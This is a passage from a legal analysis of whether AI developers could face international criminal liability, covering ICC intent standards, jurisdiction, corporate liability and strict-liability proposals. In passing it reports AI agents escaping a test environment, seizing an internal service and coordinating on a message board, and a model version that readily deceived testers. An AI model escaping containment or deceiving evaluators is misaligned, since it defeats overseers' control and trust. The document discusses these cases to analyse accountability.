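The leaders in case D, the training run with a 10% chance of human extinction, mean to carry out the run but don't mean to kill anyone. Their guilt therefore depends on whether "will occur" covers people who think only that deaths *may* occur. Lawyers in civil-law countries use the term dolus eventualis for foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it. This is close to recklessness, but a reckless person need not accept the harm and may simply hope it won't happen.

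### How the ICC settled on virtual certainty

ICC judges first ruled on this question in January 2007, in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of using children under 15 as soldiers. The pre-trial judges, who decide whether a case is strong enough for trial, held that Article 30 includes dolus eventualis. If the accused knew that the risk was substantial, judges could infer from his decision to go ahead that he accepted the harm. If the risk was low, he must have clearly or expressly accepted it.

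Even this decision did not cover ordinary recklessness. The judges gave the example of a taxi driver who speeds along a local road, confident that his skill will prevent an accident. He knows of the danger but has not accepted that anyone will die. The leaders in case D could compare themselves with him, since they too rely on their expertise. To rebut that comparison, a prosecutor would need something like a memo showing that they had considered human extinction and decided to accept it if it happened.

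In June 2009, another panel rejected dolus eventualis in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, also a Congolese militia leader. He had sent troops into the Central African Republic, where they were accused of murder, rape and looting. In the International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), the pre-trial judges reasoned that the drafters could have written "may occur" to include a mere possibility, but wrote "will occur". The judges read this as requiring "virtual certainty", meaning that the harm will follow unless something unexpected prevents it. The negotiating history supported this reading, because delegates had considered and dropped a paragraph defining recklessness.

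Another part of the Statute supports this reading. An accused cannot use drunkenness as a defence if he chose to drink and "disregarded the risk" that he would probably commit a crime as a result. That phrase describes recklessness, so the drafters evidently knew how to include it when they wanted to.

The stricter standard affected the outcome. The prosecution alleged that Bemba shared in a plan that led to the crimes, citing his troops' behaviour on campaigns in 2001 and 2002. The judges found that the evidence did not establish the required state of mind, and sent him to trial only as a commander who had failed to control his forces. He was convicted in 2016 and acquitted on appeal in 2018. A manager at an AI company could likewise argue that earlier incidents do not prove the required state of mind. If agents have escaped from a test environment twice, he has good reason to think they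 might escape again, but he may be far from certain that they will.

The trial judges convicted Lubanga in 2012, and the majority agreed that Article 30 excludes dolus eventualis. But the majority explained the test partly in terms of risk and said only that a low risk would not be enough, which left some room for argument. In 2014 the appeal judges upheld the conviction and described the standard as virtual certainty. Coco likewise concludes that the court generally requires a high degree of certainty about the criminal outcome.

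A future panel could reopen the question, because under Article 21 judges "may" follow the court's earlier decisions but do not have to. The text and the rule that the accused gets the benefit of any ambiguity would still count against the prosecutor.

### Exceptions to the general rule

The words "unless otherwise provided" allow exceptions, which the Bemba judges thought could come from the Statute or the Elements of Crimes. Their example was the rule that military commanders can be guilty if they "should have known" what their forces were doing. Lubanga's case involved an exception in the Elements, under which a person who recruits a child soldier need not know that the child is under 15 if he should have known.

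Some lawyers argue for further exceptions based on the word "wilful". The Statute lists "wilful killing" as a war crime, and in the law of armed conflict "wilful" can include recklessness. But the Elements do not specify a state of mind for the act of killing, and when they specify none, Article 30 applies. The argument is weaker still for attacks on civilians, because the Statute requires the accused to direct the attack against them "intentionally". A prosecutor could claim that customary law sets a lower standard, but under Article 21 customary law ranks below the Statute and the Elements.

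None of these exceptions does much to help a prosecutor with an AI developer, who commands no troops and recruits no soldiers.

### What the Yugoslav tribunal accepted

The Yugoslav tribunal had no equivalent of Article 30, so its judges worked out the required state of mind for each crime and each mode of liability. In several leading cases, they accepted less than near-certainty.

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, whose snipers and gunners fired on civilians. The tribunal convicted him in 2003, and in 2006 the appeal judges increased his sentence to life imprisonment. They held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes attacking them recklessly. Coco traces this to a Red Cross commentary, under which the word covers someone who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening", but not someone who never thinks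 about the result.

Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, was convicted partly for crimes that his troops committed while carrying out his orders. In 2004 the appeal judges held that a person who orders an act is guilty if he is aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone will commit a crime in carrying it out. They rejected awareness of any risk as the standard, reasoning that it would make every commander who gave an order a criminal, because soldiers may always break the law. They cut his sentence from 45 years to nine.

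The extended form of joint criminal enterprise comes from the 1999 appeal judgment against Duško Tadić. He had belonged to an armed group that raided the Bosnian village of Jaskići and killed five men, though nobody proved that he had killed them himself. The judges held him responsible because the group was driving non-Serbs from the area by force, killings were a foreseeable result, and he had willingly taken that risk.

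The judges in Tadić's case were unclear about how great the risk must be. They required him to know that deaths were the "most likely" result, but equated this with dolus eventualis, which can require only that he knew deaths were possible. Another panel pointed out the inconsistency in 2001. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) treat the test as negligence, but note that the judgment reflects dolus eventualis. They also note that the tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia refused to apply the doctrine used in Tadić's case because it was not part of customary law in 1975.

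The standard most dangerous to an AI developer may come from the 2003 trial judgment against Milomir Stakić, a Bosnian Serb politician. The judges thought a killing becomes intentional if the killer "makes peace" with the likelihood of death, and that even a minimal risk can be enough if he shows manifest indifference to the value of human life. A laboratory that knowingly took a 10% risk with everyone's life would struggle to show that it valued those lives properly.

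### A 10% chance of killing everyone

Suppose the cargo bomber's device has a 99% chance of killing the pilot. The expected number of deaths is 0.99, compared with 800 million in case D. Yet the bomber meets the ICC's test and the laboratory's leaders do not, because the test depends only on how likely the harm is, not on how many people it would kill.

No ICC judgment defines virtual certainty as a percentage. If the threshold were 95%, leaders who believed there was a 94% chance of extinction would not meet it, even though the expected number of deaths would be about 7.5 billion.

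The table compares only the leaders' state of mind with each standard. A prosecution in case D would still fail for lack of a listed crime.

| Standard | Where it comes from | What the accused must have thought | Do the leaders in case D meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual certainty | ICC's general rule | The harm will almost surely follow | No |
| Substantial likelihood | Blaškić, for ordering a crime | A crime is substantially likely | Doubtful, because 10% may be too low |
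| Dolus eventualis | Lubanga in 2007; a similar test in Galić | The harm may follow, and he accepts it | Only if they accepted the deaths and did not simply trust their own skill |
| Ordinary recklessness | Many national laws | There is a serious risk, which is in fact unjustified | Yes, unless the benefits justify the risk |
| Negligence | ICC's rule for military commanders | Nothing, if he should have known | Yes |
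| Strict liability | Proposals only | Nothing | Yes |

The ICC's rule is defensible because a person who is 90% sure that nobody will die has not chosen anyone's death, so it seems wrong to class him with murderers. Judges can still consider the number of victims at sentencing, but only after a conviction, so the size of the danger never counts against a person who was less than certain that people would die.

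Under a recklessness standard, guilt depends partly on how much harm is risked, because the risk must be unjustified. A builder with a good reason may be justified in taking a 10% chance of breaking a window. It is hard to imagine what could justify a 10% chance of killing everyone, although some developers would offer a justification.

The result also depends on how a risk is spread. Scharf and Bazzy report that the Israeli army began to use Lavender widely once it identified targets correctly about 90% of the time, and that analysts often spent only 20 seconds on each person. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a list of 50 names has no mistakes is about 0.5%. An officer who approves the whole list can be almost certain that at least one person on it is wrongly marked. The leaders in case D face a single 10% risk, so they never reach that certainty.

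That calculation would not be enough to convict the officer. He could say he believed each person on the list was a fighter, and under Article 32 a mistake of fact is a defence if it means he lacked the required intent. Courts would also be wary of treating a statistical near-certainty as intent. A company that sells a million cars can be almost certain that some will kill people, but prosecutors do not charge its directors with murder for that reason alone.

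### What developers have said about the danger

To meet any of the higher standards, a prosecutor needs evidence of what a particular person thought about a particular system before the harm occurred. AI developers have produced an unusual amount of material about the dangers of their own products, but much of it is too general to show this.

Public statements are the easiest evidence of awareness to find. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. These statements would make it hard for the signatories to claim that the danger had never occurred to them. But they concern AI as a whole over many years, and a prosecutor would have to connect them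 to a specific decision about a specific model.

At the ICC, a person's estimate that the chance of disaster was 25% could even help the defence, because it shows that he thought disaster was unlikely, not virtually certain. Under a recklessness standard, the same estimate would be among the best evidence against him.

System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards, are more specific. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The system card also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had advised against releasing an early version because that version readily deceived people. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions over biological weapons with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had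 no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

Suppose a group used a model like these to kill thousands of people, as in case C. The system card would show that the company had foreseen this kind of attack. A company that "cannot rule out" a danger knows that it is possible. That helps to prove recklessness but falls far short of virtual certainty. The prosecutor would also have to show that the accused had read the card or the test results behind it, since a chief executive may approve a release after seeing only a summary.

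Internal warnings are usually the best evidence, because they show who was told and when. In the Hugging Face incident, a manager who knew about both the alarm of 27 June 2026 and the agents' takeover of an internal service in early July would have had good reason to foresee another escape. OpenAI's explanation that its leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' message board is, in legal terms, a denial that they saw the risk. Emails, incident logs and meeting minutes could support or contradict it.

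Evidence that someone hid a warning, as Florida alleges in its civil suit against OpenAI, would be stronger still. If a court found that an executive had hidden a warning, it could infer that he understood what it meant, since people seldom hide documents they consider unimportant.

A postponed release also shows that somebody considered the danger. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying that the company needed more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI released the model in August, after its staff had tested a version they had trained for harmful uses and concluded that it stayed below the company's own danger threshold. The delay would have been damaging evidence if OpenAI had then released the model unchanged and untested, but the company used the time to investigate.

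### How the defence would use the same evidence

A defence lawyer would argue that a company which publishes its worst test results and pays for safeguards is behaving responsibly. The strength of that argument depends on which standard of intent the court applies. Under dolus eventualis it could win the case, because a person who works hard to prevent a harm has probably not accepted it. The company resembles a taxi driver who trusts his skill to avoid an accident, except that it has also taken precautions.

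Under a recklessness standard, precautions tend to prove awareness, since people rarely guard against a danger they have not noticed. They also matter to whether the remaining risk was justified. The developer of Claude Opus 4 could point out that it published the outside testers' warning and did not release the version they had tested. A developer that received the same warning and changed nothing could not make that argument.

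A defendant could add that earlier warnings have proved excessive. OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, and released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions. An executive who remembers this may honestly discount the next warning, but the excuse is weaker if that warning was a failed test rather than a vague concern.

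Precautions help least in case D. The leaders' 10% estimate already accounts for whatever safeguards the planned run has, so they cannot cite those safeguards to argue that the danger was smaller than they believed.

### Strict liability for the machine

Some scholars would drop the requirement of a guilty mind when an AI system causes the harm. *Constructing “Electronic Liability” for International Crimes* (Swart, 2023) proposes strict liability, under which a court could convict without proof of intent, knowledge or even carelessness. The main defendant would be the autonomous system, although people could still be charged separately.

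Swart gives practical reasons for this. The people behind a machine may be impossible to identify, and large programs are written by teams in which nobody understands the whole program. If guilt depends on knowledge, developers have a reason to avoid finding out what their systems do. Under her proposal, the court would ask only whether the machine caused the harm. If it did, the court could impose a fine and perhaps require guarantees that the harm would not happen again.

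She accepts that strict liability does not satisfy the desire for retribution, but argues that it can serve other purposes of international criminal law, such as deterrence and public trust. She supports this by quoting a 1944 California case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. The passage comes from one judge's separate opinion in a compensation claim, so it is weak authority for a genocide conviction.

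A more basic difficulty with the proposal is that software has no money, so its owner would have to pay the fine. This would be much like making developers pay under tort law, except that the court would also announce a conviction that condemned no human. States would have to amend the Rome Statute to allow it, as Swart acknowledges. The proposal also would not address case D, because liability would depend on harm the machine had already caused.

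Coco discusses two less radical ideas. One is to make negligence enough for a war crime conviction, so that people who design or use AI systems without sufficient care could be guilty. The other, from the legal scholar Christine Carpenter, is strict liability for "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks, under a test much like the one tort law uses for abnormally dangerous activities. Coco thinks strict liability would depart significantly from the law's principles but might be necessary where evidence of intent cannot be obtained.

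### Treating AI as a subordinate or an accomplice

Scharf and Bazzy oppose strict liability because it would allow convictions for the gravest crimes without proof of fault and would require new treaties. Governments are reluctant to accept new limits on how they fight, and some experts fear that reopening the Geneva Conventions would weaken them. Scharf and Bazzy would instead have judges adapt existing rules to the AI systems that recommend targets to soldiers.

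Scharf and Bazzy's first proposal would treat such a system as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to test it, monitor it and question its recommendations, as they would with human staff. They could be guilty if they should have known that it was producing unlawful attacks. Scharf and Bazzy would extend this to developers, procurement officers and operators, whom they regard as commanders of a kind because their decisions affect whom the army attacks.

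Their other proposal treats the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. Under this proposal, a developer who supplied a targeting system knowing that it carried a substantial risk of unlawful harm could be guilty without wanting the harm. They cite the conviction of Germain Katanga, the militia leader who helped to arm the attackers of Bogoro, as evidence that the ICC will convict a person who knowingly contributes to a crime.

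Katanga's case does not extend that far, because he knew the attackers *intended* to commit crimes. Soldiers who trust a faulty recommendation may sincerely believe they are attacking fighters. The "digital subordinate" argument has a similar weakness, because it requires judges to extend the word "subordinates" to software by analogy, which Article 22 forbids. Judges would have to interpret the existing treaty very loosely for Scharf and Bazzy to be right that their approach needs no new one.

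Even if judges accepted them, both ideas would apply only to targeting in war. They could help prosecute a developer who sold an army a badly tested system, but they would not cover the agents in case A or the training run in case D.

### Changing the standard for one crime

States could openly lower the standard for a single crime without amending Article 30, which applies "unless otherwise provided". The ecocide amendment takes this approach with the word "wanton". A new war crime might cover anyone who uses or supplies an AI targeting system while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that it will mistake civilians for fighters.

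Changing the Elements of Crimes would be quicker, since it takes a two-thirds vote of the member states and no ratification. But the Elements must be consistent with the Statute, so they could not turn "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians into a crime of recklessness.

A special rule for AI would also be hard to justify to soldiers. A general who fires old rockets into a city, knowing that one in ten will land on houses, seems no better than one who relies on software with the same error rate. Supporters of the rule can answer that software errors are harder to detect and that responsibility for them is spread among more people. These differences make prosecution harder, but they don't make the second general guiltier. It would be more consistent to follow Galić and accept recklessness as enough for guilt in all attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. Armed forces would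 resist this reform because it would expose many more of their officers to prosecution.

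## Which court could try whom

A court cannot try an executive if it has no jurisdiction over him, even with proof that he knew the danger. The ICC's jurisdiction depends mainly on where the crime took place and on the nationality of the accused, so it might be able to try one AI developer but not another who made the same decision.

### How a case reaches the ICC

Under Article 12 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over a core crime if the conduct took place on a member state's territory or if the accused is a national of a member state. A state that has not joined can file a declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction over particular events, even after they have happened. Ukraine did this twice before it became a member.

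The International Criminal Court can try a crime if either the state where it was committed or the accused's state of nationality has consented. If an American commits a war crime in Germany, the court has jurisdiction because Germany has joined it, even though the United States has not.

The UN Security Council can also refer a situation to the court, even if none of the states involved has accepted the court's jurisdiction. It did so for Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. But the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto a referral, as Russia and China did over Syria in 2014. A referral aimed at an American or Chinese laboratory would pass only if the laboratory's own government voted for it or abstained.

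The Council can also suspend an investigation for a year at a time. This too requires a resolution, so another permanent member could veto a United States attempt to stop a case this way.

### Members and absentees

The ICC has a little over 120 member states. Ukraine became the 125th in January 2025, but others have since moved to leave. Hungary gave formal notice in June 2025, two months after hosting Israel's prime minister despite the court's warrant for his arrest. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving immediately, although under the Statute a withdrawal takes effect only a year after formal notice.

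A state cannot protect anyone from prosecution for earlier crimes by leaving the International Criminal Court. The Philippines left in 2019, yet its police arrested the former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague over killings that took place while it was a member.

As Suslu notes, the United States, China, India and Russia have never joined the International Criminal Court. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China. The United Kingdom, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea are members, so the court would have jurisdiction over a core crime committed at Google DeepMind's offices in London or Mistral's in Paris.

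The court could have jurisdiction over some people at a company but not others because of their nationality. A British research director who works in San Francisco is within the court's jurisdiction wherever the crime occurs, but her American chief executive is within it only if part of the crime took place in a member state.

### Deaths in Germany and Australia, a company in California

In one version of case C, a Californian company releases a model despite internal warnings, and everyone who made the decision is American. A group then uses the model to take control of water-treatment plants in Germany and Australia, both members of the ICC, and poisons 3,000 people.

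The closest precedent concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority whom Myanmar's army drove into Bangladesh. Myanmar is not a member of the court, but Bangladesh is. In 2018 the judges held that the court has jurisdiction if at least one element of a crime, or part of one, takes place in a member state. Deportation requires the victims to cross a border, so part of the crime took place in Bangladesh. Other judges authorised an investigation in 2019 and used killing as an example. Killing includes both the act and the death, so on their reasoning the court can try a killer who acted outside the member states if the victim died inside one.

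The ICC would therefore have jurisdiction over the poisoners wherever they acted from, provided the attack amounted to a core crime. Its jurisdiction over the developer is less certain. His lawyers would argue that his own conduct, releasing a product, took place in California. The prosecutor would answer that an accomplice takes part in somebody else's crime, and that this crime took place in Germany and Australia. The prosecutor has the better argument, but the ICC has never ruled on whether it applies to a distant software supplier.

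The judges may also be wary of extending the rule. In a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026) warn that the Statute was a carefully negotiated compromise and that members will be sensitive to an expansive reading. They advise the court to be conservative about jurisdiction over cyber operations.

The same rule would make case D, the training run with a 10% chance of human extinction, unusually hard for the court to prosecute across borders. A harmful consequence gives the court jurisdiction only if it is part of the crime, and an endangerment offence doesn't require one. If a new crime punished the run itself, a run in California would be a crime committed in California. A prosecutor could argue that the run endangered people in every member state, but accepting that argument would give the ICC nearly worldwide jurisdiction, which states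 refused to give it in 1998.

If the company rented a data centre in Norway for the run, part of the conduct would take place in a member state, which might help establish the ICC's jurisdiction. According to Wilmshurst and colleagues, the "mere transit of data" through a country would not be enough under the ICC prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes, so a cable across the Norwegian seabed would not bring the run before the court. The draft policy suggested that cloud computing could place conduct in more than two states at once. Human Rights Watch (2025) broadly supported this approach but asked the prosecutor's office to clarify the principle behind it, since storing or processing data in a country is more than transit but may still be a slight connection.

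### What the prosecutor's policy covers

In its policy of December 2025, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor explains how it interprets the existing crimes. The policy does not expand the court's jurisdiction, as CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* points out. Ordinary hacking remains outside that jurisdiction. In the draft, the office gave unauthorised access to a computer as an example of a crime it cannot prosecute, so the ICC could not try case A even if the hacked servers were in Paris.

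The policy is broader on assistance. According to GMA Integrated News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*, the office considers it "irrelevant" whether the main crime is committed by computer. Someone who uses software to help soldiers find and shoot villagers can therefore facilitate a cyber-enabled crime, even though the soldiers use rifles.

The office promises to investigate crimes equally, whether or not they occur in the course of business. It is less definite about AI and leaves open how autonomous systems affect responsibility, though according to ASIL it recognises the need to understand this.

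Remote conduct is also difficult to investigate. According to Just Security, the evidence may be scattered across several countries, and suspects often hide their tracks. An AI company would be easier to identify than a gang of hackers. Most of the evidence about its decisions would be in its own records, but it would be difficult to get those records out of California.

### Whether the case is serious enough

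The ICC can reject a case that is not grave enough, even if it has jurisdiction. The prosecutor considers the scale of the crime, its nature, how the accused committed it and its effects. In 2014 the prosecutor declined to investigate an Israeli raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza, in which ten people died, because the potential cases were not grave enough. The judges asked the prosecutor to reconsider, but the decision did not change.

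Three thousand deaths would easily meet the legal test. But the prosecutor also has to choose among grave cases, and the office's policy is to pursue those most responsible, who would ordinarily be the people who planned the poisoning. Wilmshurst and colleagues note that responsibility in this sense does not necessarily follow formal rank. An executive could therefore qualify if his contribution was decisive, though that would be hard to argue if he had never heard of the group.

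### Whether a national court should go first

Under the complementarity rule in Article 17, the ICC cannot take a case that a state is genuinely investigating, even if that state is not a member. A genuine American criminal investigation of the developer would therefore prevent the ICC from taking the case. A civil lawsuit such as California's against OpenAI would not, because it is not a criminal investigation.

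The court may step in if national proceedings are designed to shield the suspect, drag on without justification, or lack independence. This is hard to prove. In 2020 the prosecutor closed an examination of British soldiers' abuse of Iraqi detainees because the office could not conclude that the British authorities had been unwilling to investigate.

A German court is the most likely to try this version of case C. Because people died in Germany, prosecutors could rely on ordinary homicide law and would not need a core crime. They might not need to prove intent either. In 2018 a Munich court convicted a man of negligently causing nine deaths because he had sold a pistol online to a teenager who used it in a mass shooting. An illegal gun sale is much easier to condemn than the release of a useful model, but the case shows that a German court can punish a supplier for a killing he did not intend.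 The maximum sentence for negligent killing is five years.

Germany would also have a better chance of getting custody of the suspect. The United States can extradite its own citizens to Germany by treaty, though it may refuse. The two countries could share evidence under ordinary legal assistance treaties or the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which both have joined, but requests can take months or years.

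If the United States refused to extradite the developer, the ICC could not take over merely because Germany had failed to obtain custody of him. Under Article 17 of the Rome Statute, a state counts as unable to prosecute only if its own courts have collapsed or are unavailable, and Germany's would be working normally. Germany could drop its investigation so that the ICC could take the case, but the United States would then refuse to surrender him to the ICC as well.

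### Arresting an American

The ICC has no police force and does not try people in their absence. Its member states must arrest people named in its warrants, but they do not always comply. Mongolia received Vladimir Putin in September 2024 despite the court's warrant for him, and the judges found that it had broken its obligations.

An American executive would be safe from the ICC at home, because federal law forbids surrendering anyone to the court. About 100 countries have also signed agreements with the United States not to hand Americans over. A warrant would still restrict travel, since the executive could be arrested in London, Tokyo or Berlin.

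Congress prepared for that possibility in 2002 by passing the American Service-Members' Protection Act. The act allows the president to use all necessary and appropriate means to free soldiers, officials and others who work for the government from the ICC's custody. It would probably not cover an executive in case C, but it might cover a contractor supplying a model to American forces, as in some versions of case B.

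In February 2025 President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions against people who help the ICC investigate or prosecute any American without the US government's consent. The order protects private citizens as well as soldiers, so investigating an American AI executive without that consent would be a ground for sanctions. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors, mainly over investigations of Americans in Afghanistan and of Israeli leaders. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge under sanctions, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his hotel booking in France.

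According to Human Rights Watch, the United States imposed sanctions on the whole court on 9 October 2026. This is a greater threat to an AI case because sanctions on an organisation normally prohibit Americans from giving it money, goods or services. An AI company could therefore argue that American law prevented it from handing over server logs or sending engineers to explain them. The court might also struggle to analyse the evidence, since American companies supply much of the software and cloud storage that large investigations use.

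### Companies in the dock

The ICC has jurisdiction only over "natural persons", meaning human beings. When states negotiated the Rome Statute, France proposed including companies, but the delegates ran out of time to agree on it, and many countries did not then recognise corporate crime in their own law.

Another international court has convicted a company, though for a minor offence. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which the UN set up after a bomb killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri in 2005, prosecuted two Lebanese media companies for contempt. They had published information about people they presented as confidential witnesses. In 2014 its appeal judges held that "person" in the tribunal's contempt rule could include a company. The tribunal acquitted the television company Al Jadeed in 2015, but in 2016 it convicted the newspaper company Akhbar Beirut and fined it €6,000.

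These cases show that an international court can try a company, but they are weak authority for charging one with mass murder. The judges relied on their power to protect their own proceedings, and the tribunal's main jurisdiction covered only individuals. ICC judges could not interpret "person" to include companies, as the tribunal did, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute expressly limits the court to natural persons.

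The African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014 would give a planned African court jurisdiction over companies for fourteen crimes, including genocide, corruption and trafficking in hazardous waste. Reckless AI development is not among them. The protocol needs fifteen ratifications to take effect and has received hardly any.

Under the Malabo Protocol, a company can be treated as knowing something even if the relevant information is divided among its staff. This rule would suit cases against AI companies. An individual at OpenAI could defend himself by showing that colleagues had seen warning signs he had not, but a prosecutor could combine what they all knew and attribute it to the company.

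A proposed UN convention on crimes against humanity is more cautious. Under the draft that the International Law Commission completed in 2019, states would make companies liable where appropriate and subject to national law. This liability could be criminal, civil or administrative, so a fine from a regulator might be enough. National courts and agencies would impose it. The UN General Assembly has scheduled the negotiating conference for 2028 and 2029, and governments may still change the text.

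### From the researcher to the board

The ICC cannot charge the company, so it would have to charge individuals within it. The case against a junior researcher who improved the model is usually the weakest, because she knows little about the customers and cannot stop a release. The case would be stronger if she adapted the model for a customer while knowing what he used it for.

The person who approves a release or a contract is easier to connect to the decision. In a large company, that may be a product manager or a head of government sales rather than the chief executive. A safety officer's written objection is good evidence in his own defence, and it may be the best evidence against the manager who overruled him.

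A chief executive can be liable for his own decisions or, as a superior, for failing to stop his subordinates' crimes. The Rwanda tribunal applied the second form of liability to a media executive, Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the radio station RTLM. The station's broadcasters incited listeners to kill Tutsi during the 1994 genocide. In 2007 the appeal judges upheld his conviction because he had the power to stop the station's staff and failed to use it. But the broadcasters had committed a crime by inciting genocide, unlike engineers who merely release a model too early.

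Another difficulty, according to Wilmshurst and colleagues, is that people who oversee a complex operation may have only a fragmented picture of what everyone in it is doing. This applies even more to a board of directors, which may meet a few times a year and read what management gives it.

A board must also have effective control, and its legal powers may not be enough to prove that it does. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A director charged with failing to stop a dangerous project could cite that episode to argue that the board could not have stopped it, though this argument would not help directors who approved the project.

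### Adding a crime to the Rome Statute

Any member can propose an amendment. If the members cannot reach consensus, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of all members. Under Article 121(5), a new crime then takes effect only for the members that accept it, one year after each does so. If a member has not accepted the amendment, the court may not try its nationals for the new crime or prosecute anyone for committing it on that member's territory.

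The provision does not mention states outside the court. On a literal reading, it would protect a German developer if Germany rejected the new crime, but not an American whose conduct harmed people in a member state that had accepted it. Members avoided this result in 2010, when they extended the war crimes on poison and expanding bullets to civil wars, by recording their understanding that the same protection applied to non-members. If they did so again, the ICC could try British and French developers for the new AI crime after their governments had accepted it, but not American or Chinese developers. British and French ministers would then have to justify this difference.

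Allowing the court to try companies would be harder still. It would require amending Article 25, and such an amendment takes effect only after seven-eighths of the members (105 of 120) ratify it. It would then bind them all, though a member that objected could leave immediately. Article 122 offers a quicker procedure, but only for institutional matters such as the judges' terms of office. Article 123 provides for conferences to review the Statute, but any amendments they adopt must still follow Article 121.

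Giving the International Criminal Court jurisdiction over another crime can take many years, as it did with aggression. The Rome Statute, adopted in 1998, listed aggression without defining it. Members agreed on a definition at a review conference in Kampala in 2010, but the court's jurisdiction began only in July 2018, after thirty ratifications and a further vote. That jurisdiction is still narrower than for the other core crimes. Unless the Security Council refers the case, the court cannot try a non-member's nationals for aggression, and members may opt out by declaration.

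States might agree on an AI crime faster than they did on aggression, because it would not raise questions about when they may go to war. But aggression was already a crime under the law applied at Nuremberg, whereas states have never agreed that endangering humanity is a crime.

### A special tribunal

States could create a separate court for a particular event or crime. The Security Council set up the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda under its power to maintain peace, but a permanent member could veto an AI tribunal. A treaty would avoid the veto. In June 2025, Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to set up a special tribunal for Russia's aggression, based partly on Ukraine's right to punish crimes on its own territory. Germany and Australia could likewise combine their powers to prosecute the poisonings in case C.

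States would have no obvious reason to create a joint tribunal to try a private AI executive. They usually create special tribunals because national courts have collapsed, because no other court has jurisdiction, or because the suspects are leaders who could claim immunity abroad. Germany's courts function and have jurisdiction, and the executive would have no such immunity. A joint tribunal could hear all the victims together and might look more impartial, but it would cost more and have no additional power to arrest anyone.

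A national court could also hold a trial on neutral ground. In 2000 Scottish judges sat at a former air base in the Netherlands to try two Libyans for the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, which had killed 270 people. They applied Scottish law, so nobody had to create a new crime. The arrangement might reassure the United States that an executive would receive a fair trial. But Libya handed over the suspects only after years of UN sanctions, and the United States could veto any Security Council sanctions against itself.

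### Regional courts

Apart from the African court in the Malabo Protocol, no region has a criminal court that could easily take on AI cases. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against governments and cannot convict individuals.

The European Public Prosecutor's Office is a more practical starting point. Since 2021 it has investigated fraud against the EU budget and prosecuted it in national courts. Under Article 86 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's governments could extend the Office's powers to other serious cross-border crimes if they all agreed and the European Parliament consented. The EU or its members would first need to define the offence, because the AI Act does not create one.

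### Universal jurisdiction

Some crimes are so serious that a state may try them even if they took place abroad and neither the suspect nor the victims are its nationals. Wilmshurst and colleagues cite a count of 106 states that allow this for at least one international crime. Some of these states require a connection, such as the suspect's presence in the country.

This would be most useful in case B, where a developer knowingly supplies a force that is committing atrocities. A comparable trial began in Stockholm in September 2023. Prosecutors accused Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, formerly of the Swedish company Lundin Oil, of complicity in war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. They alleged that the two men had asked Sudan's government to secure an oil area, knowing that its army would have to take the land by force. Both denied it. Schneiter is Swiss and did not live in Sweden, but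 in 2022 the Swedish Supreme Court ruled that Sweden could try him anyway.

National courts may also be able to try the company itself, which the ICC cannot do. In January 2024 France's highest criminal court let a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity stand against the cement maker Lafarge over payments to armed groups in Syria, including Islamic State.

Politics is the main obstacle to using universal jurisdiction. Belgium once had one of the broadest laws of this kind, and people used it to file complaints against American leaders. In June 2003 the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, suggested that NATO's headquarters might have to leave Brussels, and Belgium repealed the law within weeks. Swedish prosecutors need government approval to bring charges over international crimes committed abroad, so ministers can consider the diplomatic consequences first.

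Universal jurisdiction also depends on states already recognising the crime as international. A parliament could authorise its courts to try anyone in the world for reckless AI development, but the United States would have good grounds to object if those courts tried an American for work in California that endangered nobody in particular. States could give one another that power by treaty, but only over conduct connected with states that had joined.

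### Conduct before the law changes

A court can try crimes committed before it existed. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, which opened in 2002, could try people for atrocities from the 1990s because murdering and mutilating civilians in a war was already a crime under international law at the time. A state can also accept the ICC's jurisdiction after an attack, as long as the conduct was a core crime when it happened and took place after the Rome Statute came into force in July 2002.

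Human rights law allows trials for conduct that was already criminal, when it took place, under general principles of law recognised by the community of nations. Reckless AI development was not criminal under those principles in July 2026, so even a special tribunal could not fairly apply a new offence to the Hugging Face incident.

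## Whether the threat of prosecution would make development safer

Advocates of prosecution hope that the threat of prison would make AI companies more careful. Research on war crimes, corporate offences and banking offers some support for this, but none of it concerns AI. Experience in aviation suggests that the same threat can also make people hide their mistakes.

### What advocates expect

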